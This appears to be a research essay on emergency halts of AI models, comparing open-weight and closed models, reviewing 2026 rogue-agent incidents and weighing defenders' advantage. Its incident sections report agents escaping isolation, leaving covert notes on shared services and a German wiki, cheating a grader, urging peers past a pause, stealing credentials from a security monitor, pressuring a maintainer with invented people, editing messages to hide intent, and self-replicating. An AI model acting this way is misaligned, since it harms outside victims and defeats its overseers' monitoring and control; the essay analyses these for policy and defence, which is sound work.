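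A break-in at a single company falls between these cases, since one agent could spend days on it. Kimi K3 has completed such a break-in on a simulated network. If the task requires a model that large, mostly people who own a suitable server could still do it after a shutdown. But anyone with a good gaming computer could keep trying if a 27-billion-parameter model is also capable of it.

### How much computing power lies outside large data centers

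Nobody seems to have measured this directly. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate comes from chip sales, so it includes chips in small server rooms as well as giant data centers.

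This estimate leaves out gaming cards. Epoch AI notes that data-center products have brought in over 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, so gaming cards account for less than a fifth. Their share of the computing power Nvidia has sold could be higher, because they cost less per operation. But most have much less memory than an RTX 5090 and couldn't hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, so they are of limited use for running capable models.

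Even the AI chips are spread across many owners. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, so a government would need many more than five companies to cooperate in a shutdown. Some of the other half came from companies with very large sites, such as Elon Musk's xAI, so it is not an estimate of the share outside large data centers.

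Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power isn't used for frontier AI. OpenAI, for example, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If a halt covered only the frontier developers' machines, most of the world's AI chips could probably still run open-weight models.

A broader shutdown would have to be very thorough. If it missed just 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 150,000 could run about 4,700 copies of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s each, the number Hyperstack used. Each copy could serve dozens of agents. This calculation is rough because H100-equivalents measure speed rather than memory, and the chips would have to be in groups large enough to hold the model. But it suggests that a shutdown could stop nearly all ordinary use of the largest open-weight models and still leave enough computing power for a well-organized attacker.

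### What a shutdown does for each kind of halt

If the authorities want to stop one running system, a large model is easier to contain than a small one. An AI agent built on Kimi K3 that lost its server would have to find another with enough memory, and few such machines exist outside data centers. It could not easily run split across dozens of hijacked home computers, because the pieces of a model have to exchange data constantly and home internet connections are far slower than the links between chips in a server. The botnet that Barnett and colleagues worry about is therefore mainly a danger with models that fit on a single computer. Researchers have already tested whether a 27-billion-parameter model can copy itself from one machine to another.

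Shutting down data centers would stop a large model only while the shutdown lasted. Kimi K3's files fit on a 2-terabyte drive, so anyone could keep them and run the model again when the data centers reopened. A company that rents out bare machines may not know that a customer is running it. A shutdown would end only the hosted use of a small model, because people could still run it at home. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists about ten cloud companies that offer that model, and their customers could switch to a home copy. If the shutdown also took down the websites that distribute the files, people without a copy would have to get one from somebody who had saved it.

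A data-center shutdown makes the most difference when the aim is to stop every system above some dangerous level of capability. Suppose no model that runs on a home computer can reach that level, but an open-weight model that needs a server has passed it. Halting only the frontier models would fail, because people could still rent servers to run the open-weight one. Shutting down the data centers would stop almost everyone from running it, except those who own such a server.

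If data centers were shut down, the consumer-hardware lag would matter more than the general open-weight lag. Suppose the general lag is four months and the consumer-hardware lag is 12. A halt that leaves only two months before open-weight models become dangerous would leave ten before dangerous models can run on home computers. It might leave much longer, because open-weight developers would also lose the machines they train on. But for a state or criminal group with its own servers, the delay would still be two months, and there may be no delay at all if the dangerous model is already public.

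Governments could not keep every data center off for ten months, because banks, hospitals and much of the internet depend on them. They would have to turn most of the ordinary computers back on while keeping the AI chips off, which requires knowing where the chips are. They would also have to stop developers from training better small models. The maximum memory of a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB between May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the same index.

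## Which models cause rogue AI incidents

Small open-weight models would keep running on home computers if governments shut down data centers. How much that matters depends partly on how likely those models are to cause trouble without being told to. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several organizations that nobody had asked them to attack. Every confirmed case involved a closed model, but hardly anyone is checking what open-weight models do.

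In a rogue AI incident, an AI system takes harmful or unauthorized actions that its operator did not intend. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank and it does, that is misuse. The distinction can be unclear when someone deliberately releases an agent onto the internet and then cannot call it back. A government trying to stop that agent would face the same problem whether the incident was classed as rogue AI or misuse.

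Some experts dislike the word "rogue". Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying that OpenAI asked its agent to do something and the agent cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word fit if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but he didn't think it implied that the model had malicious goals of its own.

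### Reasons to suspect each kind of model

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so some operators will be careless and a few will be malicious. Operators can train away the model's safeguards, and most have no security team to notice when an agent misbehaves. The developer can't monitor how they use the model or withdraw it. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) worries that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" is shrinking. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

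Frontier models can get around obstacles that would stop a weaker model, and their developers put them in unusually risky situations. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off safeguards that ordinary customers face. They also give it very hard tasks and run thousands of copies at once, sometimes on company networks that hold valuable passwords. Much of this happens before release, when people know least about how the model behaves. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that even outside tests, some customers, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, can use models without the usual safeguards.

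Both suspicions could be correct. Open-weight models might cause more incidents while frontier models cause worse ones.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious incident a company has disclosed began during training. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI meant to isolate many of the agents running on these models from each other and the internet. The agents found they could leave each other notes in a shared service for installing software, and by late May some had reached the internet.

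One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at the time. But when the agents overloaded the service in early July, the people handling the outage did not realize what the notes meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents had a new message board running by July 8.

ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software flaws, was the test that led to the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, but the transcripts were so long that AI agents, which were often unreliable, had to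 do much of the reading.

Many of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check their methods, so they looked for a way to fool it.

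OpenAI first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how a model had found its answer, so the models could have submitted the answers they already had.

Some agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

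Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from a tool that monitors the company's security. Agents with such access might be able to interfere with the people trying to stop them.

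OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, more than a week after the attack began. The company then stopped the test runs and locked away the weights of the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI could halt the whole system once it knew about the attack, but most of the harm to Hugging Face had already been done.

This breach is good evidence that frontier models are the more dangerous source. It took an unreleased model, reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and hundreds of agents that pooled their work. Few people who run open-weight models could afford the chips for that many agents.

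But the breach may not have depended on a large lead in capability. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. It found that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. An open-weight developer that trains agents in the same way might produce the same behavior. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

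### Other break-ins by closed models

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organizations in six of those runs, beginning in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open.

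Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and kept going. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It released malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
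- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic thinks these cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation. The false instructions do make it more plausible for Mythos 5 and the research model, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well.

OpenAI and Meta models also broke into outside systems during tests at Irregular. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) in early August. According to Shepparton News, Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about how Meta contains its models and who authorizes reducing their safeguards during tests.

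The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July while testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately left on and the filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

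Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs are a rate of about one in 23,500. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI also counted actions less serious than break-ins. But the gap is large enough to suggest that test conditions matter a great deal, including whether the agent can reach the internet and how hard its task is.

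The test conditions were also partly to blame for the agent's misbehavior in AISI's tests. The instructions listed which networks the agents could attack, but according to OpenAI, the instructions didn't explain how agents could use the internet. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible within the rules. But AISI points out that the agent misbehaved even in some runs where it had everything it needed.

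Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to treating these incidents as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's were connected by accident, and AISI's were connected on purpose. In every case, he says, nobody was monitoring the agents.

### The German wiki

Agents have also misbehaved outside hacking tests. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (September 4, 2026) reported that agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers and used it as a message board. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, beginning in May. The agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

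The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was circumstantial at first. About half had names that suggested a link to the company, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses. Nolan (2026) says in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. Sources told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks. OpenAI said the wiki incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so didn't belong in its report on the breach.

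These agents had permission to use the web, so they didn't have to escape from anything, according to researchers who spoke to Fortune (2026). Many agents that people run at home have the same permission. An open-weight agent with a browser could also fill a small website with messages without being especially capable.

When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages. Similarly, in AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. A developer that halts its own agents can't erase everything they left on other people's websites, and an agent running on a different model might continue their work.

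### Kimi K3's test

Only one open-weight model, Kimi K3, appears in the incidents that companies and researchers reported that summer. Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills when it got onto the internet through a connection the firm had left open by mistake. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model found the benchmark's answers online and read them, but did not hack anyone.

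Frontier Security, not AISI, ran this test. It used Inspect, a set of testing tools that AISI publishes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took the result as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models, but one test without a comparison can't show that. Closed models also cheat. AISI examined a set of cyber evaluations and found that every model sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, with three other closed models in between. AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. If there is none, a weaker open-weight model may be about as likely as a frontier model to try to break the rules, though less able to accomplish much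 by doing so.

The firm's better argument is that it tested the same model anyone can download. The American models that broke into companies were either unreleased or running with fewer safeguards than customers get.

| Incident | Model | How the agents reached the internet | Known harm | Time before the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Closed | Found a way out | Control of servers, stolen credentials, private code | More than a week |
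| Anthropic's three cases | Closed | Open by mistake | Stolen credentials, access to company data | Up to three months |
| Meta's case | Closed | Open by mistake | Break-in at a third party | Not disclosed |
| AISI's test | Closed | Open on purpose | None found | About three days |
| German wiki | Closed | Had permission | Thousands of unwanted edits | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Open by mistake | None, but it cheated | Not disclosed |

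### Why the record favors open-weight models

The table may make open-weight models look much safer than they are, because it depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them. Anthropic didn't know about its three cases until it went back through its records. Two of the victims hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. AISI also searched its past tests after its incident, going through around 40,000 transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Someone who runs an agent at home may not keep transcripts, and has little reason to report that it broke into a company.

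Unequal disclosure can greatly distort the public record. Suppose closed models cause 10 incidents in a year, of which their developers disclose eight, while open-weight models cause 200, of which two become public. The record would then contain four times as many incidents from closed models as from open-weight ones, even though open-weight models caused 20 times as many.

Victims can't identify the model behind an attack by themselves. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI matched the attack to its own records. If the agents had been running on a private server, no company would have had those records, and Hugging Face might never have known which model was involved or whether a person had ordered the attack.

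Agents are hard to trace from outside. Volunteers searching for other message boards have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, most of the new sites haven't been traced to any company, and many finds are unconfirmed. Some of the agents may have been running on open-weight models, but outsiders can't tell.

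Companies' disclosures are also an imperfect guide to how often closed models go rogue. OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A company may also gain from making an incident sound impressive. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors may take a story about how dangerous OpenAI's models are as a sign of their power. However, the later reports from METR and OpenAI give enough detail to show that the Hugging Face breach was serious.

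One way around the reporting problem is to estimate how often an agent goes wrong per run and multiply by the number of runs. At Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a million runs a day would produce about 43 break-ins a day. The rate for open-weight agents in ordinary use is probably much lower, because Anthropic's models had instructions to hack something. It could be higher among people who use agents for hacking and take fewer precautions than Anthropic. With enough operators, even a very low rate would produce incidents regularly.

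A lack of ability doesn't fully explain why open-weight models are missing from the record. Anthropic says its models broke in using basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. NIST reports that Kimi K3 outperforms GLM-5.2, which had already roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. Open-weight models could probably have carried out at least the simplest of these break-ins by the time Anthropic disclosed them.

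### Agents that overstep and agents that nobody runs

"Rogue" behavior ranges from cheating on a test to running on the internet outside anyone's control. The incidents of 2026 covered only part of this range.

Agents have repeatedly gone beyond their tasks and harmed outsiders. They have also hidden what they were doing. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The AISI agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless when somebody challenged its code.

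No developer has reported that its model copied its own weights to machines outside the developer's control and kept running there. Anthropic says none of its models did so in its three cases. OpenAI's agents got into other companies' computers and used them to launch further attacks, but OpenAI could still shut the agents down by stopping its own test runs. If the weights had also been on those other computers, OpenAI would have had to find every copy.

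There is also no good evidence that any of these agents sought power for its own sake. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence from OpenAI is slightly less clear. Some agents there stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, but the group was mostly trying to pass a test.

An agent based on an open-weight model could escape its operator's control much more easily, because it can download its own weights instead of having to steal them.

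In tests that Palisade Research reported in May 2026, AI systems' success rate at self-replication had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. A University of Toronto study examined an AI worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, on a test network of 33 machines. Such experiments show that a model can spread when the setting allows it, but they can't show how often a model would try to spread without being asked, or how long it would last on the real internet, where defenders fix flaws and may notice a strange program using all of a computer's memory.

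A self-replicating agent would be far harder to stop with an emergency halt than anything in the table. OpenAI and AISI ended their incidents by shutting down computers they controlled, which wouldn't work against an agent that had spread across home computers.

### Counting incidents and counting damage

On present evidence, a closed frontier model is the more likely source of the next severe incident. Developers keep testing new models in risky conditions, and the worst known break-in came from one of those tests. Open-weight models are probably the more likely source of small incidents, or will be soon, because so many people can run them without supervision. The record gives decent support to the claim about severe incidents, but the claim about small ones is mostly an inference from the number of operators.

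Whether open-weight agents or frontier models deserve more attention depends on whether a government counts incidents or damage. Suppose open-weight agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year, at an average cost of $10,000, while frontier models cause five. Four of those five also cost $10,000 each, but the other costs $200 million.

| Source | Incidents | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 1,000 | $10 million |
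| Frontier models | 5 | $200.04 million |

Open-weight models account for more than 99% of the incidents but only about 5% of the damage. A government would concentrate on people who run agents at home if it set priorities by the number of incidents, but would spend its money on monitoring frontier companies if it set them by damage.

Based on the damage figures, if a halt could prevent half the damage from any model it reached, it would save roughly $100 million for frontier models. Being unable to halt open-weight models would cost roughly $5 million, which supports the view that this loss matters little.

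A small change in the assumptions reverses this. Suppose each open-weight incident also has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $200 million disaster. With 1,000 incidents a year, these disasters add an expected $200 million in damage annually. Halving that damage would be worth $100 million a year, but nobody could shut down all the copies of the model.

Ruling out a chance that small would take an enormous amount of data. Even if a government had complete records of 1,000 open-weight incidents and none had been a disaster, the true chance of an incident being a disaster could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The public record for 2026 contains only a few incidents of any kind that researchers have traced to an open-weight model.

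## Whether stronger models can hold off weaker ones during a halt

Being unable to halt released models matters less if the people they threaten have stronger models. A stronger model might find the security flaws in a company's software before a weaker one does, or detect an attack in time to stop it. An emergency halt undermines this defense because it shuts down the stronger models and leaves the weaker ones running.

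### Absolute and relative danger

A model is absolutely dangerous if it can do a particular harm whatever other AI systems exist. It is relatively dangerous if it can do the harm only where no stronger system opposes it. Most harms fall somewhere in between, which a simple formula can express:

danger level = a + b × D

Here D is the capability of the best AI system the defenders can use, a is the capability an attacker would need if the defenders had no AI, and b is how much that requirement rises for each unit of D. If b is zero, an attacker needs the same capability however good the defenders' AI is. If b is one, an attacker has to match every improvement in the defenders' AI.

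A halt lowers D, though not to zero. In October 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If a halt had switched off every closed model, defenders could still have used GLM-5.3, so D would have fallen by 11 points. The danger level would have fallen by the same amount if b were one, and stayed the same if b were zero. Nobody seems to have measured b, and Epoch didn't design the index for this purpose. But the example shows that defenders would still be level with attackers who use open-weight models.

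A commenter on Andrew Dickson's 2025 post about losing control of open models works on techniques developers can use to limit harm from misaligned AI. The commenter thought the world was better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, had aligned or controlled their models, even if others ran misaligned models without safeguards. The aligned or controlled models could defend against attacks by the misaligned ones, and compete with them for resources and in research. The commenter was comparing this with a world in which nobody has controlled their models, so the argument doesn't imply that the defense would always succeed.

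Scott Alexander goes further in *Open Questions On Open Weights* and expects defenders to keep the advantage even after open-weight models have caught up. He doesn't explain why, and whether defenders would keep it probably depends on the kind of attack.

### Software attacks

In software attacks, the danger a model poses depends in principle on how it compares with the models defenders use. A company can search its own code with a frontier model before anyone attacks, and once a flaw is fixed, no attacker can use it, however capable their model is. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026, gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. According to Anthropic, a Palo Alto Networks release then included over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

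But a fix protects only the people who install it. If a hospital hasn't installed a patch that the software's manufacturer released a year ago, the manufacturer's stronger AI can't protect it from that flaw. A fairly weak model that can exploit the flaw can still be dangerous to the hospital, however far it trails the most capable models.

Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports this view from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who expects attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep up. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another, but a bank that lets an agent rewrite its payment software has to be sure that payments still work afterward.

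In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex software flaws. A fix counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that being ahead at finding flaws doesn't automatically mean being ahead at fixing them.

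### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, the danger depends more on what a weaker model can do than on how far it trails the best ones, because a better model doesn't stop a weaker one's instructions for a pathogen from working. The main defenses are vaccines and diagnostic tests, and a halt wouldn't destroy any that people had already made and stored.

Alexander is fairly relaxed about bioterrorism, for reasons that have little to do with stronger models. He argues that most people who attempt it are very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. Classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale to mass killing. He also argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects the first AI-assisted deaths to frighten governments into banning everything.

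Alexander acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. Suppose attackers make one attempt a year on average, and AI takes a year to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts are independent, the chance of no attempt during that year is e^−1, or about 37%. But he thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone will probably get governments' attention first.

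The ban he expects would not reach models that people had already downloaded. If one of them were already good enough to help with a much worse attack, the warning would come too late.

Closed developers also restrict what their models will say about biology. Alexander says Claude Fable used to be quick to refuse biology questions but has since become slightly more graceful. Biologists working on defense may therefore get less help from frontier models than software engineers do, even without a halt.

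### Seizing power

The danger of an AI system seizing power depends mostly on who opposes the system, so the commenter's point about competition is strongest here. If well-behaved AI systems already do much of the work in banks, armies and laboratories, a misaligned model six months behind them would have difficulty gaining money or influence.

If a halt switched those systems off, the same model would face only humans and whatever open-weight models they could run. Institutions that had come to depend on AI might also work badly for a while. But a halt that extended to data centers would leave the misaligned model with far fewer machines to run on, and it would need many to take over anything large.

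How much protection a halt removes depends on why it began. If the frontier model is misaligned, it could never be trusted for defense, so switching it off loses little protection. But if it was switched off because criminals were misusing an aligned model, the halt also takes that model away from people who were using it for defense.

### What three kinds of halt leave to each side

| What the halt covers | What attackers can still use | What defenders can still use |
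|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, ordinary security tools, fixes already installed |
| One developer's model | Open-weight models, other closed models if they get past the safeguards | Other companies' closed models, open-weight models |
| Everything except approved defense | Open-weight models, access stolen from approved users | Frontier models for those on the list, open-weight models for everyone else |

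A total halt eliminates the defenders' lead. It also cuts off criminals who buy illicit access to closed models from resellers, but they can switch to open-weight ones. A halt will hurt defenders more as they come to rely on AI agents. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents detect and contain attacks at machine speed. Computer Weekly quotes a description of the plan as a national defense built on cutting-edge AI. If Britain runs those agents on American models, an order like the one of June 12, which barred all foreigners, would switch off part of its national defenses.

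The authorities could reduce this drawback by halting only models more capable than the previous generation of closed models. If Mythos Preview were safe to leave running, for example, defenders could fall back on it and still have a slightly better model for cyber work than attackers using GLM-5.3.

Halting one developer's model harms defenders much less. After the June order withdrew Claude Mythos 5, a security team could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some loss of quality and a few days of disruption. Attackers could have switched too, to the extent they could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

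A halt that exempts approved defenders would preserve the most protection. The US government came close to this in late June, when it restored Mythos 5 to some organizations before the public got Fable 5 back. Anthropic has since made such an exemption easier to administer. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 the company merged Project Glasswing and its program for verifying security professionals into three tiers of access. In an emergency, a government could keep one tier open and close the rest.

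An exemption makes sense if the emergency is misuse by customers. If the model itself is misaligned, the exemption would leave it running inside the networks of the organizations that most need protection. Somebody also has to draw up the list of exempt users in advance. It would include large software companies, but it might leave out a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software, or a company that has never been attacked. Criminals would have a strong reason to steal an approved user's account, because that would be one of the few ways left to reach a frontier model.

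### Whether defenders use their lead

Stronger models protect people during a halt mainly through the work defenders did with those models beforehand. Project Glasswing is the best public test of how much of that work defenders get done in a few months.

As part of the project, Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and publishes running totals. A post on Openwall (2026) quotes the figures for May 22: 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or 6%. By November 2, nearly seven months after the project began, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers were known to have patched 629 of those flaws, or 12%, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber skills by four to seven months, so they could catch up before maintainers fix most of what a frontier model finds.

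VulnCheck, a security firm that sells information about software flaws, gives much worse figures. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since September. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that part of it is valid and part rests on a misreading.

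The 37,966 findings are a poor basis for a success rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. VulnCheck also took a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings.

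The gap between the ledger's 217 patches and the dashboard's 629 is harder to explain. Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends, so the ledger probably leaves out many recent fixes. The dashboard's count also grew much faster. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, so that count rose by 208 in about two months, while the ledger's rose by 15.

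Even at the higher rate of 104 patches a month, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws. Some of those reports are probably wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing. Cornelißen points out that the totals also exclude whatever Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed quietly in their own products. Defenders as a whole have therefore fixed more flaws than the open-source figures include, but nobody outside those companies can say how many more.

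The people who check reported vulnerabilities are the bottleneck. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is limited by how many findings its human reviewers can validate. Its new service scans the code of projects that sign up, but VulnCheck complains that this shifts the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 of the reports they received. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had not yet assessed nine.

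A short halt might therefore hurt software defenders less than the loss of their best models suggests. They have thousands of known flaws to repair and more than 30,000 possible ones to review. Two months without Mythos would slow the discovery of new flaws, but maintainers could spend the time on the old ones. They would be racing attackers with open-weight models, who might find some of the same flaws independently. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

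Attackers, meanwhile, have been using cheap models. In September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But on November 24, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the main program involved. Developers built such programs to test an organization's defenses, and criminals are now using them with what the agency calls "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

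According to the passage quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the attacks disrupted some services and gave attackers a foothold in the systems of others. But the agency says that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used common tools. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC had predicted this fairly well in an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, where it expected most criminal groups to repurpose commercial and open-source models.

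The rise began about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, roughly when open-weight models were catching up with it. But attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the timing doesn't show that they needed models that good. The more worrying explanation is that defenders had used much of their new AI to find unknown flaws while many organizations still hadn't fixed the known ones, a failure that no lead in model capability makes up for.

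The next few months will be a harder test. On December 1, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organizations to reassess their risk. NCSC also wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. By then, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range AISI has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models follow at AISI's estimated lag, one might solve the same range between April and July 2027.

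### Open-weight models as a fallback for defenders

Defenders sometimes need an open-weight model even when nobody has ordered a halt. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. They first sent the logs to frontier models hosted by commercial providers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

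The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline and work out which passwords and keys the agents had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also meant that they sent no stolen credentials outside the company. OpenAI, whose models turned out to be the attackers, confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun this work with open models before the two companies' teams made contact.

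GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the models that carried out the attack. It was still useful because reading logs is easier than breaking into a well-run company, and because Hugging Face had the complete record. This suggests that b is well below one for some defensive tasks, so defenders can do them with a weaker model. However, the analysis came after the agents had taken over servers. A model that has to recognize an attack while it is happening may need to be more capable.

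Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Diana Kelley, head of security at the firm Noma, makes a similar recommendation in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, saying that no frontier provider gives people responding to an attack a verified way past the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did have programs that relaxed some restrictions for approved security professionals, since the 1Password researchers used both, but these are little help to somebody who hasn't applied before discovering a break-in.

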